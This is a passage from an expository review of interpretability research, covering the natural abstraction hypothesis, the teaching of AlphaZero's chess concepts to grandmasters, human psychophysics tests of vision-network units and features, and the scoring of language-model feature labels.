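The **natural abstraction hypothesis**, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), is a more developed argument for convergence. Hewitt and colleagues don't address it by name. The temperature and pressure of a box of gas affect things a metre away, but the position of any one molecule makes almost no difference to them. Wentworth claims that most physical systems are like this, in that a short summary carries nearly everything relevant to the rest of the world. He adds that many kinds of learner will discover roughly the same summaries, and that these are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. If so, a network that has to predict the world is likely to represent temperature, and our word for it should fit.

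In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner examined the argument. Wentworth defines natural abstractions mathematically, through redundancy. For example, any small sample of a gas would give nearly the same temperature, while information about one molecule's position is found in only one place. Chan and colleagues point out that this kind of definition doesn't establish that most learners will use the abstractions it picks out. They find that the theorems leave several key claims unproven and call for more experiments.

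They also separate the claim that learners do acquire the same abstractions from the claim that they can. A machine might have acquired some natural abstractions that people haven't learned yet but might be able to. The hypothesis therefore doesn't imply that English already has a word for everything in a network, and a concept in *M* − *H* isn't automatically a counterexample to it.

Comparisons between networks provide some support. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues took about a thousand pictures with captions. For each picture, they listed the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, and the ten whose captions a language model represented most similarly to its own caption. Then they counted how many pictures were on both lists. More capable language models agreed more with the vision models, even though the language models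 had learned from text and the vision models from images. However, the highest agreement was only about 0.16, on a scale where 1 means identical lists. Chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real, but the researchers leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a genuine difference.

Comparing nearest neighbours is reasonable if a concept's meaning depends on its relations to other concepts. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod defends such a view, called holism, in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026). Grindrod writes that researchers judge how similarly two networks capture a word's meaning by how much the word's neighbours overlap between them. By that standard, a human word could fit a network's representation fairly well but not perfectly.

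Chess allows a more direct comparison with people. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself, so it can't have copied concepts from human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) nevertheless found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the representations that emerged during its training. This is probably the best evidence for convergence here, but the study, like any search for known concepts, couldn't show how much of the network was outside *H*.

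Some recent evidence points the other way. Psychologists have asked people to list the properties or situations that come to mind for abstract words such as "justice", and then sorted the answers into categories such as bodily experience, emotion, social life and word association. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave the same task to 21 language models. Using 293 words, they tested whether theken words with a high share of emotional answers from people, for example, also had a high share from a model. The best model's correlation with people, averaged over the categories, was about 0.37. They estimate that two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer answers about emotions and inner states.

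Translation may account for part of this, since the original study used German words and the models got English ones. But a second experiment, with another word list and other categories, gave a similar result, at best 0.33 between models and people, compared with 0.91 between people. Larger models were not reliably closer to people in the first experiment, which counts against the idea that scale will close the gap. The models also resembled one another much more than they resembled people, so networks can converge on representations that differ from ours.

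The gap nearly closed when Chlapanis and colleagues asked models to rate 751 nouns on 14 named scales, such as how strongly a word relates to emotion or to colour. The best model's agreement with people was about 0.76, against an estimated 0.89 between people, and larger models did better on this task. The models can apparently use human categories when someone names them, but don't rely on them in the same way otherwise. This is a concern for tests that use only concepts from a list, because a network may pass them while organising its own answers differently.

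### More than one correct description

Measurements of a network often fit more than one set of concepts, so the data alone can't show which set the network has. Philosophers call this **underdetermination**. Both sides have so far assumed that a network has one definite set, and that the only uncertainty is whether our words match it.

A small invented network shows how this happens with sparse autoencoders. Suppose that it represents a red square by adding a direction for the colour to a direction for the shape:

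*h* = *r* + *s*

Suppose a network represents a red square as the sum of a red direction and a square direction, which have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. One sparse autoencoder (SAE) might learn four directions for red, blue, square and circle, and rebuild the red square exactly by using the red and square directions in an amount of 1 each. Another might learn four directions for red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle, and rebuild it exactly from a single direction in an amount of √2. Standard SAE training penalises the total amount, which is 2 for the first SAE and about 1.41 for the second. Training therefore pushes the SAE towards directions for whole objects, even though we built the network to keep colour and shape apart.

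Real networks are harder because nobody knows how training built them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers get coarser or finer features depending on the settings they choose, and have no principled way to decide which set is right. Circuits have the same problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues searched very small networks exhaustively and found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit could fit several interpretations. This may help explain why experts studying much larger models sometimes reach conflicting accounts of one behaviour.

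Williams and colleagues think this is a failure only if we assume there is one true decomposition to find. Biologists explain an animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to know, without treating any one level as the real one. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding for a given purpose.

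This position is sensible, but it doesn't make all descriptions equally good. If a later layer of the invented network uses only colour, a researcher can show it by swapping *r* for its blue counterpart, then separately swapping *s* for the circle. Someone with the whole-object features could also state the result, but would have to say that "red square" and "red circle" have the same effect, and nobody could truthfully report that the layer uses shape. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, also point to structure that doesn't depend on the choice of method. Features may differ between separately trained SAEs while the overall space they cover stays the same, and the algorithm that a circuit carries out may stay fairly constant while its components change.

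When several descriptions are equally faithful, an expert can choose the one that readers from outside the field will find easiest to understand, without losing accuracy. Most people would find "red" and "square" easier to work with than a long list of coloured shapes. But a reader who sees only the chosen description can't tell that others would have fitted equally well.

### Seeing with concepts

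Philosophers of science have long doubted that anyone can look at raw results without using concepts. Norwood Russell Hanson argued in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958) that observation is "theory-laden", meaning that what we see depends partly on what we already know and believe. Thomas Kuhn made a similar case in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), with the example of a photograph of particle tracks in which a student sees broken lines and a physicist sees a record of familiar events. What people see in a page of top-activating examples also depends on what they know, although most people can at least read the words.

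Hu and colleagues extend the point from observers to their methods. They note that the results of activation patching can change with how researchers corrupt the input and what they measure, so a result depends on some of the experimenter's assumptions before anyone looks at it.

People can notice that something doesn't fit their concepts, even if those concepts mislead them at first. Kuhn himself describes an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards, a few of which had the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades. At first people confidently called that card a six of spades or a six of hearts. With longer exposures, most of them noticed that something was wrong, and after a few such cards they usually had little trouble identifying the rest.

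Theory-ladenness also leaves open whose concepts a reader needs. Reading the examples for feature 4,117 takes the concept of a deadline, which almost every adult has without learning it from an interpretability researcher. The student in Kuhn's example, however, needs training in physics to read the particle tracks. Researchers have to test case by case whether a finding about a network requires everyday concepts or specialist training, for instance by asking ordinary people to predict from images what a vision unit will respond to.

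### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The chess study by Schut and colleagues is the closest thing to a test with concepts that had no established names. They wanted to find concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, and then see whether very strong players could learn them.

They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and represent it as a direction in AlphaZero's activations. To find one without a list of human concepts, they used the program's own search. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations, prefers one and rejects others. The researchers compared the activations along a preferred continuation with those along a clearly worse one, and looked for a list of numbers *v*, most of them zero, such that at every step

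*v* · *z*(preferred) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected)

Here *z* is the activation, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If the inequality holds, the preferred plan contains at least as much of the concept as the rejected plan at every step. For a concept that the plan avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The team took its starting positions from games in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This made the team more likely to find something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

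Most of the candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. First they checked whether a concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions exemplifying the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Then they checked for novelty by rebuilding each *v* from directions that are common in AlphaZero's games, and again from the same number of directions that are common in grandmasters' games:

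novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed another 27.1% of what remained. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters. The novelty filter is rough because it compares AlphaZero's representations of positions that have come up in games, and a grandmaster may well know an idea that rarely comes up.

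The four players were all current or former world champions. In the first phase, they tried to solve puzzles, each a position in which AlphaZero's preferred plan used one of the concepts. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and continuations. In the third, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or third phase. The players never saw a name or description of any concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

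| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together the players went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51, or from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. The article prints +6 for the fourth player, which doesn't match its counts.

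The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain very unlikely to be chance, but that standard error seems too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, and because scores are counted in whole puzzles, the standard error works out to at least 0.3. The gain would still be larger than chance would usually produce, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

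A bigger difficulty is that the grandmasters had no control group. When Schut and colleagues taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison, and it improved much less. They describe no such comparison for the grandmasters, whose only baseline was their own earlier score. After studying a dozen surprising solutions, a player might just start looking for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think top players are less susceptible because they already look for such moves. They call the study a proof of concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim describe it more confidently, as showing that the concepts were alien but learnable.

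In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to provoke Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, which justifies a detour that looks like a waste of time. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a long-term advantage. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose the game.

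Strong players know each of these ideas, but the combination surprised the grandmasters. The researchers tried to describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and defensive aims, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They admit that this description may miss much of the concept, and that it isn't immediately clear what its puzzles have in common. Yet the score of the player who studied the puzzles rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4. If the improvement is real, the player could predict some of AlphaZero's moves from a concept that nobody in the study could properly describe.

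That result is some evidence against the claim that understanding AI requires new words. Schut and colleagues say they could do without new language here because champions can pick up a concept from examples, but that other fields may need it. The result also fits the natural abstraction hypothesis, which suggests that people can learn a useful concept even if a machine found it first.

But if the examples worked, they did so because the players were already experts. The players were among the top 0.004% of those with an international ranking, and Schut and colleagues chose them because they suspected that only people at the frontier of chess knowledge could learn the concepts. They add that other players might need a different way of teaching. The grandmasters received no labels, but they had decades of experience with chess concepts such as the weakened king, the sacrifice and the value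 of a queen. Without those concepts, a beginner looking at the same puzzle would see only a bishop taking two moves to reach a square it could have reached in one.

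## Experiments in which people predict what a vision unit responds to

Nearly everyone has had decades of practice at looking at things, so networks that process images are a good place to test whether untrained people can learn what a unit responds to without being given a label. A research group in Tübingen, Germany, has run experiments on this since 2020, using methods from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how people's judgements depend on what they perceive.

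### The matching task

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, introduced the basic task. They used GoogLeNet, also called Inception V1, an image classifier from 2014 that learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Their units were feature maps, and they averaged each map over the whole image to get one number per photograph. A trial works like this:

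1. The researchers run 50,000 photographs through the network and sort them by the unit's activation.
2. They show the participant nine photographs from the top of the ranking on one side of the screen and nine from the bottom on the other.
3. Between them they show two new photographs, one from each end of the ranking.
4. The participant clicks on the one that they think also activates the unit strongly, and says how confident they are.
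5. The screen shows the right answer, and the next trial is about a different unit.

If one side shows dogs' faces and the other shows buildings, people can easily choose a close-up of a terrier over a church. Other units respond to stripes or colours, or to things that have no obvious name.

In some trials, the researchers replaced the 18 reference photographs with synthetic images called feature visualisations. A program makes each image by starting from random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to push the unit's activation as high (or as low) as it can. Many researchers expected these images to be more precise than photographs, because a photograph of a dog usually contains other things too, such as a lawn or a sofa.

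Ten people took part in the first experiment. They chose correctly in 92% of trials when the reference images were photographs and in 82% when they were synthetic. With no references, they did little better than chance. All ten already knew about this kind of network, so the 92% and 82% figures, which are the paper's headline results, apply to experts. The evidence about lay people comes from a second experiment, with 23 participants.

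The percentages also look better than they are, because someone who knows nothing will still be right half the time. Suppose people know the answer in a share *k* of the trials and guess in the rest. Then

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2

which means that *k* = 2 × accuracy − 1. An accuracy of 82% gives *k* = 64%, and 92% gives *k* = 84%. So participants would have had to guess in 36% of the trials with synthetic images and in 16% of those with photographs, which is a bigger difference than the accuracies suggest. The correction is crude, since people often have a hunch that is neither knowledge nor a pure guess. A person whose hunches were right 82% of the time would get the same score without ever knowing the answer.

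### What the experimenters supplied

The participants never saw a label for a unit. With lay people, the researchers also avoided technical vocabulary. They called the strongly activating pictures the "favorite images" of a "computer program" and asked which of the new pictures would be another favourite. People can evidently predict something about a unit without an expert's name for it.

In the second experiment, accuracy depended on how many reference images people saw. It was 73% with one strongly activating photograph and 91% with nine strongly and nine weakly activating photographs. By the formula above, the share of trials in which people knew the answer rose from 46% to 82%, although the additional photographs came without any words. More synthetic images raised accuracy less, from 64% to 72%.

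A few participants said the weak images helped them answer by exclusion. If one of the new photographs clearly belonged with the weak images, they chose the other. The kind of reference image could also make a large difference for a particular unit. For two of the 45 units in the first experiment, four of the ten participants answered correctly with one kind of reference and nine did with the other.

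Participants had no say in the rest of the setup. The experimenters chose the photographs, decided to study single feature maps, and took both the references and the new photographs from the extreme ends of the ranking. Borowski and colleagues used the extremes to find the best performance people could reach. They also had participants choose between only two pictures. Someone exploring a network alone would first have to decide which of its thousands of units to look at and what to ask about them.

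The easy units seemed to respond to clear shapes or parts of objects, while the hard ones often had varied reference images with no familiar concept in common. But Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised when participants found the right photograph, and they don't know how the participants did it.

### Lay people and experts

The second experiment had 13 lay participants and 10 experts, and the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly (*p* = .44). If expertise made no difference, a gap at least as large as the observed one would still appear in about 44% of such experiments. The result therefore doesn't support a difference between the groups, but it doesn't rule one out.

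How large a gap could the experiment have missed? In the first experiment, accuracy with synthetic images had a standard error of about 2 percentage points across ten people. That implies a standard deviation between individuals of about 2 × √10, or 6.3 points. If people varied as much in the second experiment, the standard error of the difference between the two groups would be

6.3 × √(1/13 + 1/10) ≈ 2.7 points

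A difference usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant. So if experts were five points better than lay people, an experiment of this size would miss the difference more than half the time. To show that the groups are practically equal, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a gap they could ignore, then test enough people to rule out a larger one.

Critics had suspected that published feature visualisations come from unusually clear units, so Borowski and colleagues compared nine units that looked easy to interpret with randomly chosen ones. The hand-picked units were not significantly easier with photographs (*p* = .59) or with synthetic images (*p* = .18), but they were significantly easier when the researchers analysed both kinds of image together (*p* = .035). Borowski and colleagues reasonably conclude that the effect is small if it exists,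 but it would be wrong to report that there was no difference.

Outsiders can use these displays if they predict well with them, even if they aren't exactly as good as experts. Later experiments provide much more evidence that outsiders do predict well, because the researchers recruited hundreds of online workers without requiring any knowledge of machine learning.

### Covering part of a photograph

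A unit that responds to dogs' heads and a unit that responds to the grass behind them may have very similar top-activating examples, so a participant could do well on the matching task without knowing which unit they were looking at. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore asked people to predict how changing a photograph would affect a unit's response.

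The experimenters took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet unit and covered part of it with a plain square. They tried every possible position for the square and kept the two that left the activation lowest and highest. Participants saw both versions and had to choose the one that activated the unit more. This is harder than the original task because the two pictures differ only in where the square is. Each participant saw only one kind of reference image, and 50 online workers completed the test for each kind.

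Participants were right in about 68% of trials with synthetic images and 60% with no reference images. They did about as well with photographs (66% or 67%), with a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. The results did not show the supposed advantage of synthetic images, which is that they isolate the cause of a unit's response.

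The 60% is above chance because most photographs have a subject. Always choosing the version that leaves the main object visible gives 63%, without any information about the unit. If we put this 60% in place of the 50% for guessing, the share of trials in which the synthetic images gave people the answer is

*k* = (0.68 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.20

or one trial in five.

The online workers' low accuracy probably wasn't due to inattention. The only experts in the study, its two first authors, took the whole test themselves and scored just one to six points higher. They aren't a typical sample of experts, but they had designed the task, so they understood it. A few units were easy, including one that seems to respond to yellow and black together, but for most units accuracy was close to chance or a little above it.

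Zimmermann and colleagues point out that a square of fixed size can't always cover exactly the part of a picture that matters, so a different test of causal understanding might give better results. Even a perfect score would show only that people know what activates a unit, not how the unit affects the rest of the network.

### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

All of this work studied one small network. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the matching task again to compare nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, a 2022 design with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million photographs and others from 400 million. More than 1,900 online workers took part, and 76,000 of their answers passed the quality checks.

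With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks. Neither larger networks nor more training data helped, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. This null result is more informative than the one about lay people and experts, because the researchers decided in advance that a difference of ten percentage points between networks would matter in practice and calculated how many units they needed to test to detect it. They chose 84 units at random from each network, and 30 people judged each unit.

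The 80% applies only to photographs at the extremes of the ranking. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the experiment with new photographs from closer to the middle of the ranking, keeping the same references. The mildest version used photographs at the 99th percentile, where about 12,800 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images still activate the unit more strongly. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell close to chance when they were synthetic images. It was lower still at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The units that had been easiest did not reliably stay easy.

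People had apparently learned what a unit's most extreme photographs look like, but much less about how it responds to the rest. This seriously limits how useful their knowledge is, since nearly all the photographs a network processes are ordinary ones. An auditor who sees nine ambulances and concludes that a unit detects ambulances may be right about the photographs that activate it most, yet have no idea what it contributes when the network processes a photograph of a normal street.

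Zimmermann and colleagues asked participants which set of reference images a new photograph fitted better, so participants could answer without knowing that the question was about a network. The experimenters then interpreted "this picture goes with those" as "this unit will respond strongly". Someone could therefore get every trial right without learning anything they would recognise as a fact about AI.

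### Checking the guessing level

The score expected from guessing may not be 50% if people can rule out the wrong answer. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this on two of the nine networks in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking (about 25,000th of 50,000), which reveal almost nothing about what activates the unit. People still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32.

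Writing *g* for this measured level, the correction becomes

*k* = (accuracy − *g*) ÷ (1 − *g*)

and it changes the comparison between the two networks:

| Network | Accuracy in the 2023 study | *k* if guessing gives 50% | Measured *g* | *k* using measured *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 66% | 60.0% | 57.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 60% | 53.6% | 56.9% |

ResNet-50's lead almost disappears. Colin and colleagues instead subtract *g* from the accuracy, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead. It is debatable which correction is better, but small differences in raw accuracy clearly aren't a safe basis for ranking networks. Colin and colleagues did not run this control on GoogLeNet, though the 84% and 64% calculated earlier are probably too high as well.

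A participant who rejects a photograph because it resembles the images that activate the unit weakly is using a real fact about the unit, so calling all of this guessing would be slightly unfair. But the participant knows only that the unit doesn't detect, say, corn, and most people who ask what a unit responds to want to know more than that.

### A program in place of the participants

Testing people is expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that covering the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet alone would cost about $25,000. They released their data so that others could look for a cheaper substitute. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues also had psychophysics data from the group for *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023). In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel presented a fully automatic version of the matching task in *Measuring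 Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*.

Their program uses DreamSim, an existing tool that estimates how similar two pictures would look to a person. For each of the new photographs, A and B, it calculates the average similarity to the strong references and to the weak ones. It then computes

margin = [sim(A, strong) − sim(A, weak)] − [sim(B, strong) − sim(B, weak)]

Suppose A has a similarity of 0.60 to the strong images and 0.30 to the weak ones, while B has 0.40 and 0.35. The difference is 0.30 for A and 0.05 for B, so the margin is 0.25. Because the margin is positive, the program favours A. A formula then converts the margin into a probability of choosing correctly, and the unit's score is the average probability over 20 such pairs. The researchers adjusted only one number to fit human results, using 5% of the units that people had judged.

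The automatic scores correlated with human accuracy at 0.98 for averages over whole networks and 0.80 for single units. Each unit's human score is noisy because it comes from only about 30 answers, and the researchers estimate that even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82. They also selected the units with the highest and lowest automatic scores from those nobody had tested in two networks, and tested 236 new participants on them. As predicted, the participants found the high-scoring units much easier. Dreyer and colleagues report a similar result for their own computed measures of how clear or how similar the concepts in a set of example images look. These measures often did better than the human participants.

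The program predicts almost perfectly which units people will find easy, using only the resemblance between pictures and no hypothesis about what a unit detects. This doesn't prove that people also judge by resemblance, because someone who thinks "dog faces" will usually pick the same photograph as someone who goes by overall resemblance. But it does mean that a high score on the matching task is weak evidence that a person has formed any concept of the unit.

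When Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel followed a ResNet-50 through its training, its units scored well above chance even at the start, when their weights were random. An untrained unit still computes something, and the photographs that activate it most strongly probably share a colour or a texture. A person who matched them correctly would be right about what the unit responds to, but wrong to infer that the network had learned a concept.

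The automatic measure was also used to compare 835 networks with more than 70 million units in total, which would have cost more than a billion dollars with human participants. GoogLeNet had the highest average score. Networks that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that training networks to do well on such a measure may produce networks that score highly but that people still can't understand.

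### From units to features in newer models

Most of these experiments tested single units, but researchers now mostly study features. Colin and colleagues' main study tested features, which they found by training sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers. These models split an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Two of the transformers were trained on labelled photographs. The other four are general-purpose models trained on photographs with captions (CLIP and SigLIP) or on photographs alone (DINOv2 and DINOv3).

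Participants saw one synthetic image and nine photographs for each feature, with a heatmap on each photograph showing where the feature was active. Some participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active, and others wrote a short description of the feature. Neither task offered a pair of pictures to choose between, so participants could not answer by ruling one out. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people recruited online.

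The scoring of a click allows for the fact that some features are active over a large area and are easy to hit by accident. A click scores 50 if it lands where activity is average for that photograph and 100 if it lands on the strongest point. For example, if the average lies at the 70th percentile of all the pixels and the click lands on a pixel at the 91st, the score is

50 + 50 × (91 − 70) ÷ (100 − 70) = 85

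The researchers scored each description by using CLIP to compare it with the most active patches of the nine photographs. A description of some other feature would score about 0.19 on average, and the highest score was 0.35.

| Model | Learned from | Click score | Fit of description | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labelled photographs | 86.0 | 0.273 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.274 | 3.43 |
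| CLIP | photographs with captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | photographs alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | photographs with captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | photographs alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 3.68 |

People did far better than chance on every model, so the earlier results were not limited to old networks or single units. The task was different, so we can't tell whether features are easier to understand than units. The four general-purpose models scored below ViT-B, an older kind of model of the same size. Features confined to a small area were easier to understand, perhaps because a diffuse heatmap makes it hard to see what the highlighted regions have in common.

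Colin and colleagues also conclude that how well people can interpret a model is unrelated to how well it performs. This is another null result that proves little, because it rests on only six models. The correlation between click scores and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, which is not significant for six models but is almost the same as the −0.5 found with the automatic measure across 835 models. The two studies measure different things, so the agreement may be a coincidence, but the data are compatible with better models being harder to interpret.

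The study also improves on the matching task by using features known to affect a classifier's decisions. For each of 559 photographs, the researchers picked the three features that contributed most to the decision. Participants did not have to say what the features contributed to. The descriptions only had to fit the most active patches of the nine photographs, so a good score doesn't mean that a description would hold for weaker activations, where people had done so badly in 2023.

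Participants' descriptions also made it possible to compare how well they understood a feature with how well they thought they did. They were most confident about DINOv2, which other researchers have treated as a good example of interpretable representation, but it had the lowest click score of the six models, and participants' descriptions of its features agreed least.

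## Names for language-model features and how well they fit

Language-model features respond to text, and reading enough excerpts to see what they have in common takes much longer than looking at nine photographs. Researchers therefore often share a label instead of the excerpts. It is harder to check whether a label is true than to read it.

### Ratings by people

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, asked people to rate neurons and SAE features from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. For each one, the rater saw

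- the tokens on which it was most active;
- the tokens whose probability changed most when the researchers switched it off;
- a series of excerpts, with darker shades of blue for stronger activation.

The rater wrote a description of the neuron or feature, then scored from 0 to 100 how interpretable it was and how complex its meaning was. The researchers chose some neurons and features at random. The others were the 30 with the largest estimated effect on one of two tasks. In one task, the model had to choose the right verb form after a phrase like "The athlete that the managers like". In the other, a classifier built on the model had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies.

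| How the researchers chose them | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Largest effect on the grammar task | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Largest effect on the professions task | 36.0 | 81.5 |

These are averages of how interpretable the raters found each item. They don't measure understanding, because nobody checked whether the raters could predict anything from their descriptions. A rater may confidently describe a feature as "text about politics" and give it 90, even if it actually responds to plural nouns. Marks and colleagues noticed that raters often made this kind of error, describing the subject of the excerpts and overlooking the grammar. This may partly explain why features from the grammar task scored lower than those from the professions task. Confidence was also a poor guide in the vision experiments.

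Marks and colleagues recruited their raters, whom they call crowdworkers, from the Slack channel of ARENA, an AI safety training programme whose members are machine-learning researchers. They acknowledge that this choice certainly influenced the results, and that ratings from a random sample of people would probably vary more. The averages might well be lower too, since a lay person may not know how to interpret a list of tokens whose probabilities changed. The 81.5 is therefore evidence that experts find some features easy to describe, but little evidence of whether other people would.

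### Labels written by a language model

An SAE may have a million features, far more than people can read about one by one. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed the work to GPT-4. The team, which was then at OpenAI, used it to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. The procedure was as follows:

1. Run a large collection of text through GPT-2 XL and find the excerpts that activate the neuron most.
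2. Show GPT-4 these excerpts with the activation on each token, and ask for a short explanation.
3. Give a model the explanation without the activations, and ask it to predict the activation on each token of some excerpts.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the score.

The last two steps are a forward simulation in which a language model takes the reader's place. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, even if every prediction is half the right size, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

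In its announcement, OpenAI reported that over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8 but the vast majority scored poorly. Most of the neurons with high scores were not very interesting. The team also hired contractors to write and judge explanations, and GPT-4's explanations were worse than the human ones. The contractors may not have been lay people, so this comparison doesn't show who can write a good label.

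Predicting an activation for every token takes a lot of compute, so later scoring methods use simpler tasks. In **detection**, a judge model is given the label and an excerpt and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in the excerpt. In **fuzzing**, a token in the excerpt is highlighted, and the judge predicts whether the feature is active on that token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used both. For comparison, it also scored an SAE with random weights, which got 0.54 for detection and 0.55 for fuzzing, barely better than guessing. However, SAEs trained on untrained networks can yield features with convincing labels.

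These scores depend heavily on the choice of excerpts. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, includes a detection test that uses 14 sequences of text for each feature. Two are the strongest examples, two are from a sample that favours strong activations, and ten are random. The score is the share of sequences that the judge gets right. If none of the random sequences activates the feature, a judge who always answers "no" will get 10 of the 14 right, or 71%, so a score of 0.7 may mean that the label is useless.

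### Precision and recall

A label can be wrong in two ways, and a single score may hide both. Suppose a feature is active on 100 snippets of text in some collection, the label "coffee" fits 80 snippets, and 60 are in both groups. Then

precision = snippets in both groups ÷ snippets the label fits = 60 ÷ 80 = 75%

recall = snippets in both groups ÷ snippets that activate the feature = 60 ÷ 100 = 60%

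Precision is below 100% because the feature is inactive on 20 snippets about coffee. Recall is below 100% because it is active on 40 snippets about something else. If the collection contains 10,000 snippets, the label is wrong about only 60 of them, which makes it 99.4% accurate. But a label that fitted nothing at all would be 99% accurate. Researchers often combine the two measures into an F1 score:

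F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

which is about 0.67 here.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, used these measures to test the GPT-4 labels. They took each label literally, to mean that the neuron activates on everything the label covers and nothing else. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8.

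To measure precision, the researchers had another model, GPT-3.5, list 20 words or phrases that the label covers and write a sentence around each. Then they checked whether the neuron was active on those words. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for passages that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the label covered them. They checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and left out the wrong and ambiguous ones.

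Average precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. With labels paired with random neurons, F1 was 0.00, so GPT-4's labels did contain information about the neurons. But these were the best-scoring labels, about one in 180, and they accounted for only half of what activated the neurons. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active for "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, supposedly for the names of mathematicians, scientists and artists, was active for Einstein but not Stephen Hawking.

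Labels with higher GPT-4 scores didn't tend to fit better either, since the correlation between the score and F1 was −0.1. The score is therefore not a reliable way to pick out the best labels, but it may still be useful over its full range, since all the scores here lay between 0.8 and 1.

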